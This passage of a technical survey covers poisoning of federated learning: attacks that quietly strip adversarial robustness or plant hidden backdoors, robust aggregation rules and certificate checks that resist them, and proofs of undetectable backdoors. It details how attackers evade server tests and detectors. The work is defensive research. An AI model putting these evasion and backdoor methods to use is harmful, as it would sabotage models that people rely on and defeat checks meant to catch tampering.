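Their certificates follow a whole set of possible inputs through the network at once. They represent the set as a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and several independent deviations:

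$$\hat{x} = \eta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon_i \le 1$$

An example from the paper has two inputs that can each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. As zonotopes, they are 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ and 0.25 + 0.25ε₂. Suppose the next layer computes two scores, a = 2x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Then

$$a = 0.75 + 0.5\epsilon_1 + 0.25\epsilon_2, \qquad b = 0.25\epsilon_1 - 0.25\epsilon_2$$

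Score a lies between 0 and 1.5, and score b between −0.5 and 0.5. From these ranges alone, b could exceed a by up to 0.5. But both scores depend on the same ε₁ and ε₂, and subtracting them gives a − b = 0.75 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, which is never below 0. The zonotope therefore proves that b can't exceed a.

The method loses precision at a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If b passes through one, its true range becomes 0 to 0.5. A zonotope can't represent the result exactly, so the method adds a new deviation ε₃ to cover every possibility, and the calculated range is −0.25 to 0.5. This extra width builds up over many layers. Any certificate the method finds is still valid, but the method can fail to certify an image that is safe.

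The server computes two figures from these bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate. The certified loss of an image is

$$L(z, y) = \max\left(0,\; \max_{q \neq y}\,(z_q - z_y)\right)$$

where $z_q - z_y$ stands for the most by which the bounds allow the logit of a wrong class q to exceed the correct one. In the example above, with a as the correct class, the certified loss is 0. If the bounds don't rule out a wrong answer, the loss measures how far they are from doing so.

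After each round, the server also measures clean accuracy and accuracy under standard PGD. It accepts the new model if all three accuracies are at least 90% of their values in the previous round and the average certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skips the round.

Zizzo and colleagues simulated 500 participants, 175 (35%) of them malicious, and drew five per round. The server took the median of the five updates. The attackers waited until the model was close to convergence and they held at least three of the five places, enough to control the median. They then installed either a distilled model or an adversarially trained one with a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern of vertical stripes that stayed within the perturbation budget.

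The next table compares the honest and sabotaged models, with accuracies in percent. For MNIST, the full budget is 0.25 and the small budget is 0.1. For CIFAR-10, they are 8/255 and 1/255.

| Data set | Model | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, full budget | Certified accuracy, small budget | Certified loss, small budget | Certified loss, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | 98.78 | 92.03 | 91.4 | 0.15 | 33 |
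| MNIST | Distilled | 97.23 | 95.22 | 0.0 | 8,500 | 44,000 |
| MNIST | Backdoored | 98.81 | 94.10 | 0.0 | 51 | 202 |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 72.71 | 40.24 | 60.0 | 0.13 | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled | 78.35 | 44.17 | 0.0 | 2.1 million | 370 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored | 74.70 | 32.47 | 41.0 | 1.14 | 15,000 |

The distilled models were more accurate than the honest ones under PGD. Their clean accuracy was close to normal or higher, which the attackers had not achieved against Krum. Both distilled models would therefore have passed a test that measured only clean accuracy and PGD accuracy. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model would have failed the 90% rule even without certificates, because its PGD accuracy is only 81% of the honest model's.

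At the full budget, the bounds were so loose that certified accuracy was zero for every model, including the honestly trained ones. Only the certified loss distinguished the models. Part of the difference for the distilled models comes from the size of their logits, since multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies the certified loss by 100. This helps the server, because an attacker who shrinks the logits to reduce the loss also brings back the gradients that distillation was meant to hide.

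A slow attack is a bigger problem for the acceptance rule. The rule compares each model only with the previous one, so robust accuracy could fall by 10% per round and be less than half its original value after seven rounds. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers join at random and can't coordinate across rounds in this way. Comparing each model with the best earlier one would prevent the gradual decline, although robust accuracy also fluctuates during honest training.

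### An attacker who knows about the certificates

Certifying an image can take seconds, so the server certified only 1,000 images for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. Zizzo and colleagues tested an attacker with perfect knowledge of those images. The attacker first trained a distilled model, then adjusted its weights to match the expected certificate scores on the server's images while preserving the effect of distillation.

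When the server checked only certified accuracy at the small MNIST budget of 0.1, the attacker partly succeeded. The model passed all the checks but had little resistance to changes of up to 0.25. However, it became more robust to changes of around 0.1, including on test images outside the certification set.

Matching the certified loss at the full budget was much harder. The attacker had to start with a budget of 0.1 and increase it in steps of 0.01. With 500 images to match, it found no solution in 72 hours, and the server was checking 1,000. Matching more images also made the model more robust in general, so even a successful attacker would have had less damage left to hide. On CIFAR-10, the attempt didn't produce a working model. The same approach failed with the backdoor, because the adjustment removed the backdoor and left a robust model.

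These results are encouraging, but they come from one attack method and small networks. A solution may exist even though the search stalled, and Zizzo and colleagues suggest that larger models might have the capacity to meet both goals.

They also call the certification unassailable, which is true of the mathematical network but not always of the one that runs on a computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this difference by building the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ into an MNIST network as a switch. The sum is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has too few digits to keep the 1. The network had 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and every certification method they tested missed the switch, including DeepZ, the zonotope method that the federated defence uses.

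In that form, an ordinary accuracy test on the machine that will run the model would reveal the problem. A switch that removed only robustness would be harder to notice, but the attacker's specially constructed neurons would have to survive the server's aggregation. Certifying the model at the precision and order of operations used in deployment would help, if these don't vary.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

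Cryptography sets a more basic limit on what a robustness test can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a model can hide a way to change its answer to any input by slightly altering that input. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier, and the trainer could later sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

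Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. To use the backdoor, someone with the key hides a valid signature in small details of the input, such as the last digits of the requested loan amount, and the check then determines the output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. PGD and AutoAttack would therefore give the same results for both. An inspector who examines the weights might still recognise the signature check.

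The second construction withstands such an inspection. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing this distribution from the proper one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Adding the secret key to any input reverses the network's answer.

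Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from this that a backdoor could hide a lack of robustness. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust models. If it had an undetectable backdoor, a trainer could produce a model with an adversarial example for every input, and nobody could tell that model from a robust one.

This is consistent with the certificates, because a valid certificate can't exist for an input that has an adversarial example within the certified range. If an efficient method could certify the honest models, it would fail on the backdoored ones and so tell them apart. A backdoor can therefore escape detection when the weights are inspected only if no efficient method can certify the honest models.

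Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the main version of the second construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. A robustness test could therefore show that the model is fragile, even though the tampering remains undetectable.

Other work from 2026 extends the idea to practical networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026) hid backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Their proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent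 Space* (2026) proposes another method for pretrained classifiers.

All these results assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, or at least the weights that the user receives. An ordinary participant in a federation controls neither the starting weights nor the other participants' updates. A participant who replaces the shared model under plain averaging comes closest to having this control, but only until the next honest updates change the weights. A malicious server would have it throughout.

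Attackers who only poison data are even more limited. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that they can't achieve this kind of secrecy if the rule for triggering the backdoor enters training only through the labels. The model has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get.

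A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. Each calculation has a random input, so an attacker can't arrange for the answer to be wrong for a particular x and y. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), and the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right.

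The same approach works on a model with good average accuracy if the true answers approximately follow a suitable mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. A sabotaged model that keeps its clean accuracy still meets the first condition. But a defender can't use the approach on photographs, because nobody knows a rule for working out the class of one image from the classes of random others. Randomized smoothing doesn't solve this problem, because it only uses noisy copies of the same image. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen image without noticeably reducing accuracy elsewhere.

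## Do robust aggregation rules protect robustness?

Tests of the shared model can reveal sabotage only after it has happened. A server can also limit the effect of malicious updates by using a robust aggregation rule to combine the updates it receives. Under plain averaging, one participant in 40 can replace the whole model. Robust aggregation prevents that, but several attackers who send less conspicuous updates can still gradually reduce the model's robustness over many rounds.

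### How each rule limits an attacker

If trimmed mean drops the b smallest and the b largest of m values, weight k becomes

$$w_k = \frac{1}{m-2b}\sum_{i \in S_k} U_{i,k}$$

where $S_k$ is the set of participants whose values remain. In the single-weight example of the replacement attack, the attacker sends −31 and 39 honest participants send 1. With b = 2, the server drops the −31 and three of the honest values, and the rest average 1. The attack has no effect.

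Yin and colleagues proved that trimmed mean limits the damage as long as b is at least the number of attackers, f. For simple bowl-shaped loss functions, and leaving aside constants, logarithms and the number of weights, the error in the trained model is at most

$$\frac{b}{m\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where n is the number of training examples per participant. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is the price of protection, and it shrinks as n grows, because participants with more data send more similar values and leave attackers less room to hide. (For neural networks, whose loss functions are more complicated, the proof only limits how large the gradient can still be when training ends.)

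With the median, the server doesn't have to guess how many participants are malicious. If attackers are a minority, the median lies within the range of the honest values, however extreme the malicious ones are. Yin and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 5% of participants training on reversed labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median. Their formal guarantee for the median is of little use for neural networks because it requires more participants than the model has weights.

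Krum compares whole updates and picks the one with the lowest score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert U_i - U_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the m − f − 2 updates nearest to update i. Blanchard and colleagues explain why the score leaves out distant updates. If it included them, one attacker could send a huge update that shifted the overall average, and an accomplice could send exactly that average, which would have the lowest score.

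Their proof has a condition that the usual limit of "just under half" leaves out. The true gradient has to be longer than the typical error in an honest participant's estimate by a factor of more than

$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(m-f+\frac{f(m-f-2)+f^2(m-f-1)}{m-2f-2}\right)}$$

With 51 participants, η is about 10 if one is an attacker and 177 if 24 are. Gradients get shorter as training converges, so Krum's guarantee is likely to lapse just when a one-shot replacement works best. Krum may still choose a good update then, but this is no longer guaranteed.

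Distance also doesn't show whether two updates differ slightly in many weights or greatly in one. Suppose two honest updates differ by 0.001 in each of a million weights, so the distance between them is 1. A malicious update that differs from an honest one by 1 in a single weight, and matches it everywhere else, is just as close. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* proposed Bulyan to address this weakness by adding a second step that checks each weight separately. With 12 attackers among 51 participants, the first step (repeated Krum) selects m − 2f = 27 updates, of which at least 15 are honest. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) reports that attacks designed for Krum can still work against Bulyan because of this first step.

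Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a version called centred clipping. Let d be the change that a participant wants to make to the model, and c a reference change, such as a running average of past changes. The server replaces d with

$$c + \min\left(1, \frac{\rho}{\lVert d-c \rVert}\right)(d-c)$$

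The server leaves changes within a distance ρ of the reference c as they are and moves those farther away back to that distance. Each attacker can then move the average at most ρ/m away from c. Clipping doesn't fail at any particular number of attackers, but the shifts they cause can add up. In the earlier single-weight illustration, two attackers were enough to hold the model at the non-robust value despite clipping.

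| Rule | Condition | Most attackers tolerated among 40 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ b < m/2 | 2, 4 or 8, if the server cuts 5%, 10% or 20% from each end |
| Median | f < m/2 | 19 |
| Krum | m > 2f + 2 | 18 |
| Bulyan | m ≥ 4f + 3 | 9 |
| Norm clipping | None | No fixed limit |

### Unhardening against trimmed mean and median

The one-shot attack by Kim and colleagues failed against both rules they tried. On CIFAR-10, one attacker among 40 left robust accuracy at 42.3% with trimmed mean (5% cut from each end) and 41.6% with the median, compared with 42.7% for the hardened model before any attack. The largest loss on the other data sets was five points, with trimmed mean on CelebA. Without an attacker-free run of trimmed mean on CelebA, it is hard to tell whether the attack or the rule caused that loss.

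The repeated attack did much better. The next table gives its results on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds, with robust accuracy in per cent. β is the factor by which the attackers scale down the replacement. "Left over" is the number of malicious values that can survive trimming if they all lie on the same side of the honest participants' values. "Shift" is the calculated distance that the model moves in the first round of the single-weight example, in which the model starts at 1 and the attackers want 0.2.

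| Attackers | Cut from each end | Left over | β | Shift | Robust, trimmed mean | Robust, hybrid defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 of 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 12.0 | 22.5 |
| 10 of 40 | 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 of 40 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 12.1 | 23.7 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% throughout. The toy calculation ranks the cases in much the same order as the experiment. Robustness was almost zero where the calculated shift was 0.16 or more, and around 12% where it was about 0.05 or less. A single malicious value per weight can evidently do a lot of harm if it gets through in every round.

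In all four cases, the attackers outnumbered the values cut from each end, so the condition f ≤ b didn't hold. The results show what happens when a server underestimates the number of attackers, and they don't contradict the guarantee for trimmed mean. Against five attackers, cutting 20% from each end would have met the condition.

Kim and colleagues report one experiment that did meet this condition. On CIFAR-100, ten of 50 participants attacked while the server discarded the ten highest and ten lowest values. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.2, the attackers could "somewhat" bypass the defence. This evidence is thin because the paper gives the result only as a curve and the hardened model had just 10.6% robust accuracy to lose.

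An attack could still plausibly succeed in part, because trimming doesn't cancel the attackers' influence even when it removes all their values. Suppose 40 honest participants send values spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.4, and ten attackers send lower values. The server removes the ten lowest values, which are all malicious, and the ten highest, which are all honest. The remaining 30 values, all honest, lie between 0.6 and 1.2 and average 0.9, whereas the full set of 40 honest values averages 1.

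The median protected robustness better. The attackers raised β from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but they removed the model's robustness only when they made up more than half of the 40 participants. A minority of attackers still lowered it slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because unhardening updates lie close to honest ones, but the same sorting effect could also explain it. If ten of the 40 participants always send low values, the median falls a third of the way up the honest values instead of halfway. With 19 attackers, it is close to the lowest honest value. For most weights, a low honest value does little harm in one round, but the attackers can choose which way to push each weight and do so in every round.

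False labels and random noise, two crude attacks that Kim and colleagues tried for comparison, reduced robustness less than unhardening did under trimmed mean. Updates that don't have to preserve clean accuracy tend to lie further from the average of honest participants' updates, so trimming removes more of them.

Kim and colleagues cite privacy as a reason to use other rules even if the median works. They say that the median requires the server to examine individual updates, and they class trimmed mean with plain averaging as a linear rule that avoids this. I don't think the distinction holds. To trim the extremes, the server has to sort individual values, just as it does to find the median, so neither rule works directly with secure aggregation.

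Their hybrid defence is a compromise based on this distinction. The server uses the median for the five of the network's 21 layers where robust and ordinary models differ most, and trimmed mean for the rest. As the table shows, this preserved more robustness than trimmed mean alone, but the best result was still only 23.7%. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew which five layers had the stronger protection could try to remove robustness through the other 16, and nobody has tested whether that works. If privacy doesn't favour trimmed mean after all, using the median for every layer seems better.

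### Shifts within the honest range

Attackers can also send values that look normal for every weight. Zizzo and colleagues tested one such attack, *A Little Is Enough*, which Baruch and colleagues published in 2019. The values that honest participants send for a weight vary around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The attackers all send μ + kσ, with k small enough that some honest participants send more extreme values.

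Zizzo and colleagues tested trimmed mean with 24 attackers among 51 participants and set k to −1.5, so the attackers submit μ − 1.5σ. If the 27 honest values follow a normal distribution, about 7% of them, or roughly two, fall below that value. With the 24 malicious values, 26 of the 51 are then at or below it. The median is the 26th value, so it will often be the attackers' own. The version of trimmed mean in this experiment keeps only the m − 2f = 3 values nearest the median, and all three may then come from attackers.

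The attack on Bulyan used 12 malicious participants, with k set to −1. If all 12 malicious updates pass the Krum stage, they make up 12 of the 27 values for each weight, and about two of the 15 honest values should lie below them. The median is then again near the attackers' value, but the shift is only one standard deviation.

The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Rule | Attackers | Clean, no attack | Clean, attacked | Robust, no attack | Robust, attacked |
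|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 24 of 51 | 99.03 | 93.98 | 92.82 | 46.20 |
| MNIST | Bulyan | 12 of 51 | 99.06 | 96.57 | 92.71 | 79.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 24 of 51 | 85.07 | 70.02 | 69.07 | 50.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan | 12 of 51 | 88.94 | 78.09 | 69.97 | 60.09 |

On MNIST, the model trained with trimmed mean lost half of its robust accuracy but only five points of clean accuracy, even though the attackers were trying to stop training from converging rather than to reduce robustness. The two losses were closer on Fashion-MNIST, where clean accuracy fell by 15 points and robust accuracy by 19.

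These figures overstate how well the defences work, because Zizzo and colleagues recorded the highest robust accuracy each attacked model reached during training. With trimmed mean on MNIST, robust accuracy peaked at 46.20% and then dropped quickly.

These attacks stayed within the number of attackers that each rule tolerates, unlike those in Kim and colleagues' trimmed-mean results. They still don't break any guarantee, because a shift of 1.5σ in every weight gives a squared error of only 2.25 times the variance of the honest updates, well below the worst-case factor of eight for 24 attackers among 51. With that many attackers, the guarantee is too weak to protect robustness. Bulyan faced half as many attackers, which may explain its better result as much as its design does, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

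### When honest participants differ

All these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, which is a problem when honest participants have different data or train differently. Adversarial training can add another difference, because some participants may lack the computing power to generate adversarial examples.

Kim and colleagues tested robust aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 without any attackers. They first spread adversarial examples evenly, so that these made up 40% of each participant's training set. They then had only 15 of the 40 participants generate them, while keeping the total about the same. If all participants had equal amounts of data, those 15 would have trained almost entirely on adversarial examples. Compared with the even split, the uneven split lowered robustness by 14% with trimmed mean and by 20% with the median.

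Suppose the 15 participants who use adversarial training send 1 for some weight, and the other 25 send 0.2. Plain averaging gives 0.5. Trimmed mean, with four values cut from each end, gives 0.48. The median gives 0.2, the same as if nobody had used adversarial training. Real updates overlap much more, so the measured loss was smaller. But the median, which was best at stopping saboteurs, was also worst at preserving the work of an honest minority. If most participants skip adversarial training to save time, a model aggregated with the median could lose robustness even without saboteurs.

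Servers can reduce the differences between updates before applying a rule. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing these defences, includes several ways to do so. One is nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its m − f nearest updates, itself included. If the server in the example allows for ten attackers, each update becomes an average of 30. The 15 hardening participants' values become 0.6, the other 25 become 0.33, and the median rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Mixing therefore recovers some of the lost hardening, at least in this toy case.

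The server also has to decide how many attackers to allow for. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed what happens when that guess, written f̂, is wrong. If it is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. If it is high enough, the squared error can still reach at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{m-f-\hat f}$$

times the variance of the honest updates, under any rule that tolerates f̂ attackers. With 16 participants and no attackers at all, this factor is 0.33 if the server allows for four and 0.78 if it allows for seven.

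They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with trimmed mean and 16 participants. Any attackers sent random noise. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent.

| Attackers allowed for | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, nearly even data | 4 attackers, very uneven data | 4 attackers, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
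| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

When participants have similar data, a server can safely assume many attackers because doing so barely reduces accuracy. But when the data is very uneven, allowing for seven attackers who don't exist lowers accuracy by 22 points.

An operator who guesses too low in this experiment finds out at once, because accuracy falls to around 10%, the level of random guessing. Unhardening is harder to notice this way, because in Kim and colleagues' tests clean accuracy still looked normal when the server cut too few values. An operator might even loosen the cutoff to improve clean accuracy on uneven data, which would let more malicious values through.

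### Newer rules and newer attacks

Researchers published many more aggregation rules and attacks in 2025 and 2026, but they measured success by clean accuracy or by how often a backdoor works. None of the papers discussed here seems to report robust accuracy. The ByzFL benchmark, for instance, scores a rule by its clean accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks, so a model that had lost only its robustness would score well. Any conclusion about unhardening drawn from these papers is therefore an inference.

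Some of the new rules have much stronger guarantees. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025) calls median and trimmed mean weak rules because their worst-case error can grow with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that is a factor of about 32,000. An attacker can exploit this by shifting every weight by a small, normal-looking amount, since a billion small shifts add up to a large one.

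Their own rule, RandEigen, is designed to detect such coordination. The server finds the direction in which the updates are most spread out and randomly removes updates, with a higher probability for those further from the average in that direction. It repeats this until the spread stops changing. Honest updates differ from one another in many directions, while coordinated attackers all shift their updates in the same direction, so these stand out along it even if no single weight looks unusual. To keep the computation manageable, the server searches a compressed copy of the updates.

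RandEigen stopped all ten attacks that Lee and colleagues tried, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The proof covers attackers who make up less than a twelfth of participants, or at most three of 40, and the tests included up to 20% attackers. Five colluders among 40 would be outside the proof but within the tested range. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might succeed by biasing each training step only a little, as a repeated unhardening attack with a small β would.

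Other rules aim to tolerate more attackers. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) kept the success rate of a backdoor on CIFAR-10 below 10% when up to 45% of participants were malicious. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) let the server learn how much weight to give each participant while it trains the model. They report the largest gains with very uneven data and many attackers.

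*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that requires only one honest participant and an honest server with its own trustworthy data set. The server uses this data to group participants by loss. Whether this would stop unhardening depends on how the server computes that loss. A non-robust model has a low loss on unaltered images, so the server would probably accept the malicious participants' updates. If it ran PGD on its images first, their models' loss would be high and they would stand out, unless they had also masked their gradients.

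Attackers have also become more adaptive. In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) describe a backdoor attacker that checks after each round whether the new shared model has picked up any of the backdoor. If it hasn't, the attacker makes the next update look more like an honest one, and if it has, the attacker strengthens the attack. This raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 47.07% across nine robust aggregation rules, even though the attacker didn't know which rule the server was using. An attacker trying to weaken robustness could get the same feedback more easily by running PGD on each new model, and could then adjust β in response.

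Attackers may not need to coordinate. In *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), each malicious participant worked alone, using only its own data and the shared models it had received. It used those models to estimate how far it could shift its update without being detected. The attack evaded eight defences on six data sets, but it was designed to lower overall accuracy. Weakening resistance to adversarial examples without coordination would be harder, because a lone participant has too little data to make a non-robust model that still classifies ordinary images well.

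A server could also switch between rules as conditions change. Yue and colleagues found that every existing defence they examined failed against at least one attack. They built a hybrid that chooses among several rules in each situation, and it was more reliable than any single rule. They then designed an attack, Trapsetter, that steers the model towards nearby weights where it performs badly. It did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier attacks. Unhardening also moves the model to nearby weights, but there the model performs well on every test except a robustness test, so a hybrid that chooses its rule by clean accuracy would get no signal to switch.

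## What can training methods and certificates guarantee?

Robust aggregation limits how far malicious participants can move the shared model, but it doesn't guarantee robust accuracy. Some defences come closer to protecting it by changing training so that poisoned data do less harm. Others come with a proof that a stated amount of tampering can't change the model's answer. Most of this work assumes a single collected data set and an attacker who alters examples, so it applies more directly to data poisoning than to update poisoning.

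### Training with a larger budget

The stability attack works because PGD uses its whole perturbation budget to undo the attacker's shift. A larger training budget should leave PGD room to change the weak features too. Tao and colleagues proved that doubling the budget is always enough when the attacker changes each training image by at most ε and the defender wants robustness to changes of up to ε.

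The proof takes only a few lines. Let x be an original image and p the attacker's change, so that the training set contains x + p. At test time, someone may alter the original image by any δ of size at most ε. The distance from the altered training image to the attacked image x + δ is then

$$\|\delta - p\| \le \|\delta\| + \|p\| \le 2\varepsilon$$

The ball of radius 2ε around the altered image therefore contains the whole ball of radius ε around the original. The worst loss in the larger ball can't be lower than the worst loss in the smaller one:

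$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le 2\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+p+\xi, y) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Adding this up over all training images shows that a model with low adversarial loss at 2ε on the altered data also has low adversarial loss at ε on the original data. The defender doesn't need to know p.

The theorem applies to training images. It doesn't guarantee that training can reach a low loss at 2ε, or that the robustness will carry over to new images, where adversarially trained networks tend to lose much of it.

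Less than double the budget can be enough. In the feature model, the altered weak features average 0.3, and PGD with a budget of 0.3 can push that average to zero, so the classifier learns nothing from them. Tao and colleagues proved that with any smaller budget, the classifier still relies on all the weak features. On CIFAR-10, they tried budgets between 8/255 and 16/255, and 14/255 worked best for standard adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training.

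| Training method | Budget | Training images | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | Original | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Standard | 8/255 | Altered | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Standard | 14/255 | Altered | 80.00 | 48.63 |
| TRADES | 12/255 | Altered | 79.63 | 47.83 |
| MART | 14/255 | Altered | 77.29 | 47.67 |

The larger budget raised robust accuracy by 13 points, slightly above what standard training achieved on the original images. Clean accuracy fell by eight points, but the poison had inflated it by six, so the net loss is closer to two. Less demanding measures did not help as much. Blurring the training images brought robust accuracy to 40.07%, and an automatic mix of other image transformations left it at 35.07%.

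An operator who suspects poisoning still has to guess how much the attacker can change each pixel. ADVIN, for example, changes pixels by up to 32/255. By the same proof, robustness to 8/255 would require training at 32/255 + 8/255 = 40/255, or about 0.157. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so balls of radius 0.157 around them overlap, and no classifier can label every point in both balls correctly.

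The proof also assumes that the label y is correct. If a cat picture is labeled "dog", a larger budget trains the model to classify a larger region around that picture as "dog", which could make false labels more harmful. A larger budget gives no protection against update poisoning, because the budget is a setting in the participants' training software, and a participant who sends weights of its own choosing can ignore it.

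### Penalising curvature

Deferred poisoning increases the curvature of the loss around each example. He and colleagues countered it by penalizing that curvature during the victim's training. The next table shows the penalty's effect on three networks after the attacker had altered all of CIFAR-10. "Smallest change" again means the smallest PGD change that fools the model, so higher is better. Both this and clean accuracy are in per cent.

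| Network | Measure | Original data, ordinary training | Altered data, ordinary training | Altered data, adversarial training | Altered data, curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Smallest change | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| VGG16 | Clean accuracy | 89 | 75 | 78 | 80 |
| ResNet-18 | Smallest change | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.31 |
| ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | 81 | 76 | 79 | 71 |
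| ResNet-50 | Smallest change | 1.48 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.54 |
| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | 78 | 74 | 78 | 68 |

All three networks ended up harder to fool with PGD than ordinary networks trained on the original data. The repair was less complete against FGSM, where VGG16 reached 1.72% instead of 1.86% and ResNet-50 reached 2.51% instead of 2.84%. Clean accuracy rose by five points on VGG16 but fell by five or six on the ResNets, where adversarial training had raised it.

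It matters which curvature the penalty reduces. Deferred poisoning acts on the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a popular training method, instead flattens the loss with respect to the model's weights, and it had no effect on VGG16, where the smallest successful change stayed at 0.50%.

These results don't establish how robust the repaired models are. He and colleagues measured only the distance to the first successful attack, and all three of their attacks use gradients. A penalty that flattens the loss could also mask gradients, and a gradient-free test such as Square Attack would help rule that out. The penalty may also do little against other poisons. In the feature model, the ordinary classifier is a weighted sum, so its output doesn't curve, yet an attacker can easily reverse that output by exploiting its 300 small slopes.

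### Proofs against altered training data

A certificate against poisoning proves that a prediction would be the same for every training set the attacker could have produced. Retraining the model on each of those sets is infeasible, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

Partition-and-vote does this by keeping the effects of the tampering apart. An operator splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and answers with the class that gets the most votes. Each altered example belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading class has a votes, the runner-up has b, and the attacker controls r parts, the answer can't change as long as

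$$a - r > b + r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

The argument holds whatever the attacker does to the images, the labels or even the weights of the models it controls. But each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi's 2020 version used 3,000 models for MNIST, which leaves about 20 labelled images for each. Training them took about 20 hours, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025).

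Differential privacy limits each example's influence by adding randomness to the training. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two data sets A and B that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(A)\in S] \le e^{\lambda}\,\Pr[M(B)\in S] + \delta$$

(λ is usually written ε, but here ε already stands for the perturbation budget.) The definition is meant to hide whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If nobody can tell from the model whether an example was included, that example can't have changed the model much.

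Suppose δ = 0, λ = 0.1, and random training runs on the honest data give the correct answer for some image with probability 0.9 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.1. Each altered example can lower the first probability and raise the second, each by a factor of at most e^0.1. With r altered examples, the correct answer stays more likely as long as 0.9e^(−0.1r) > 0.1e^(0.1r), which holds for up to ten examples. This guarantee applies to the average over many training runs, so any single model may still be wrong.

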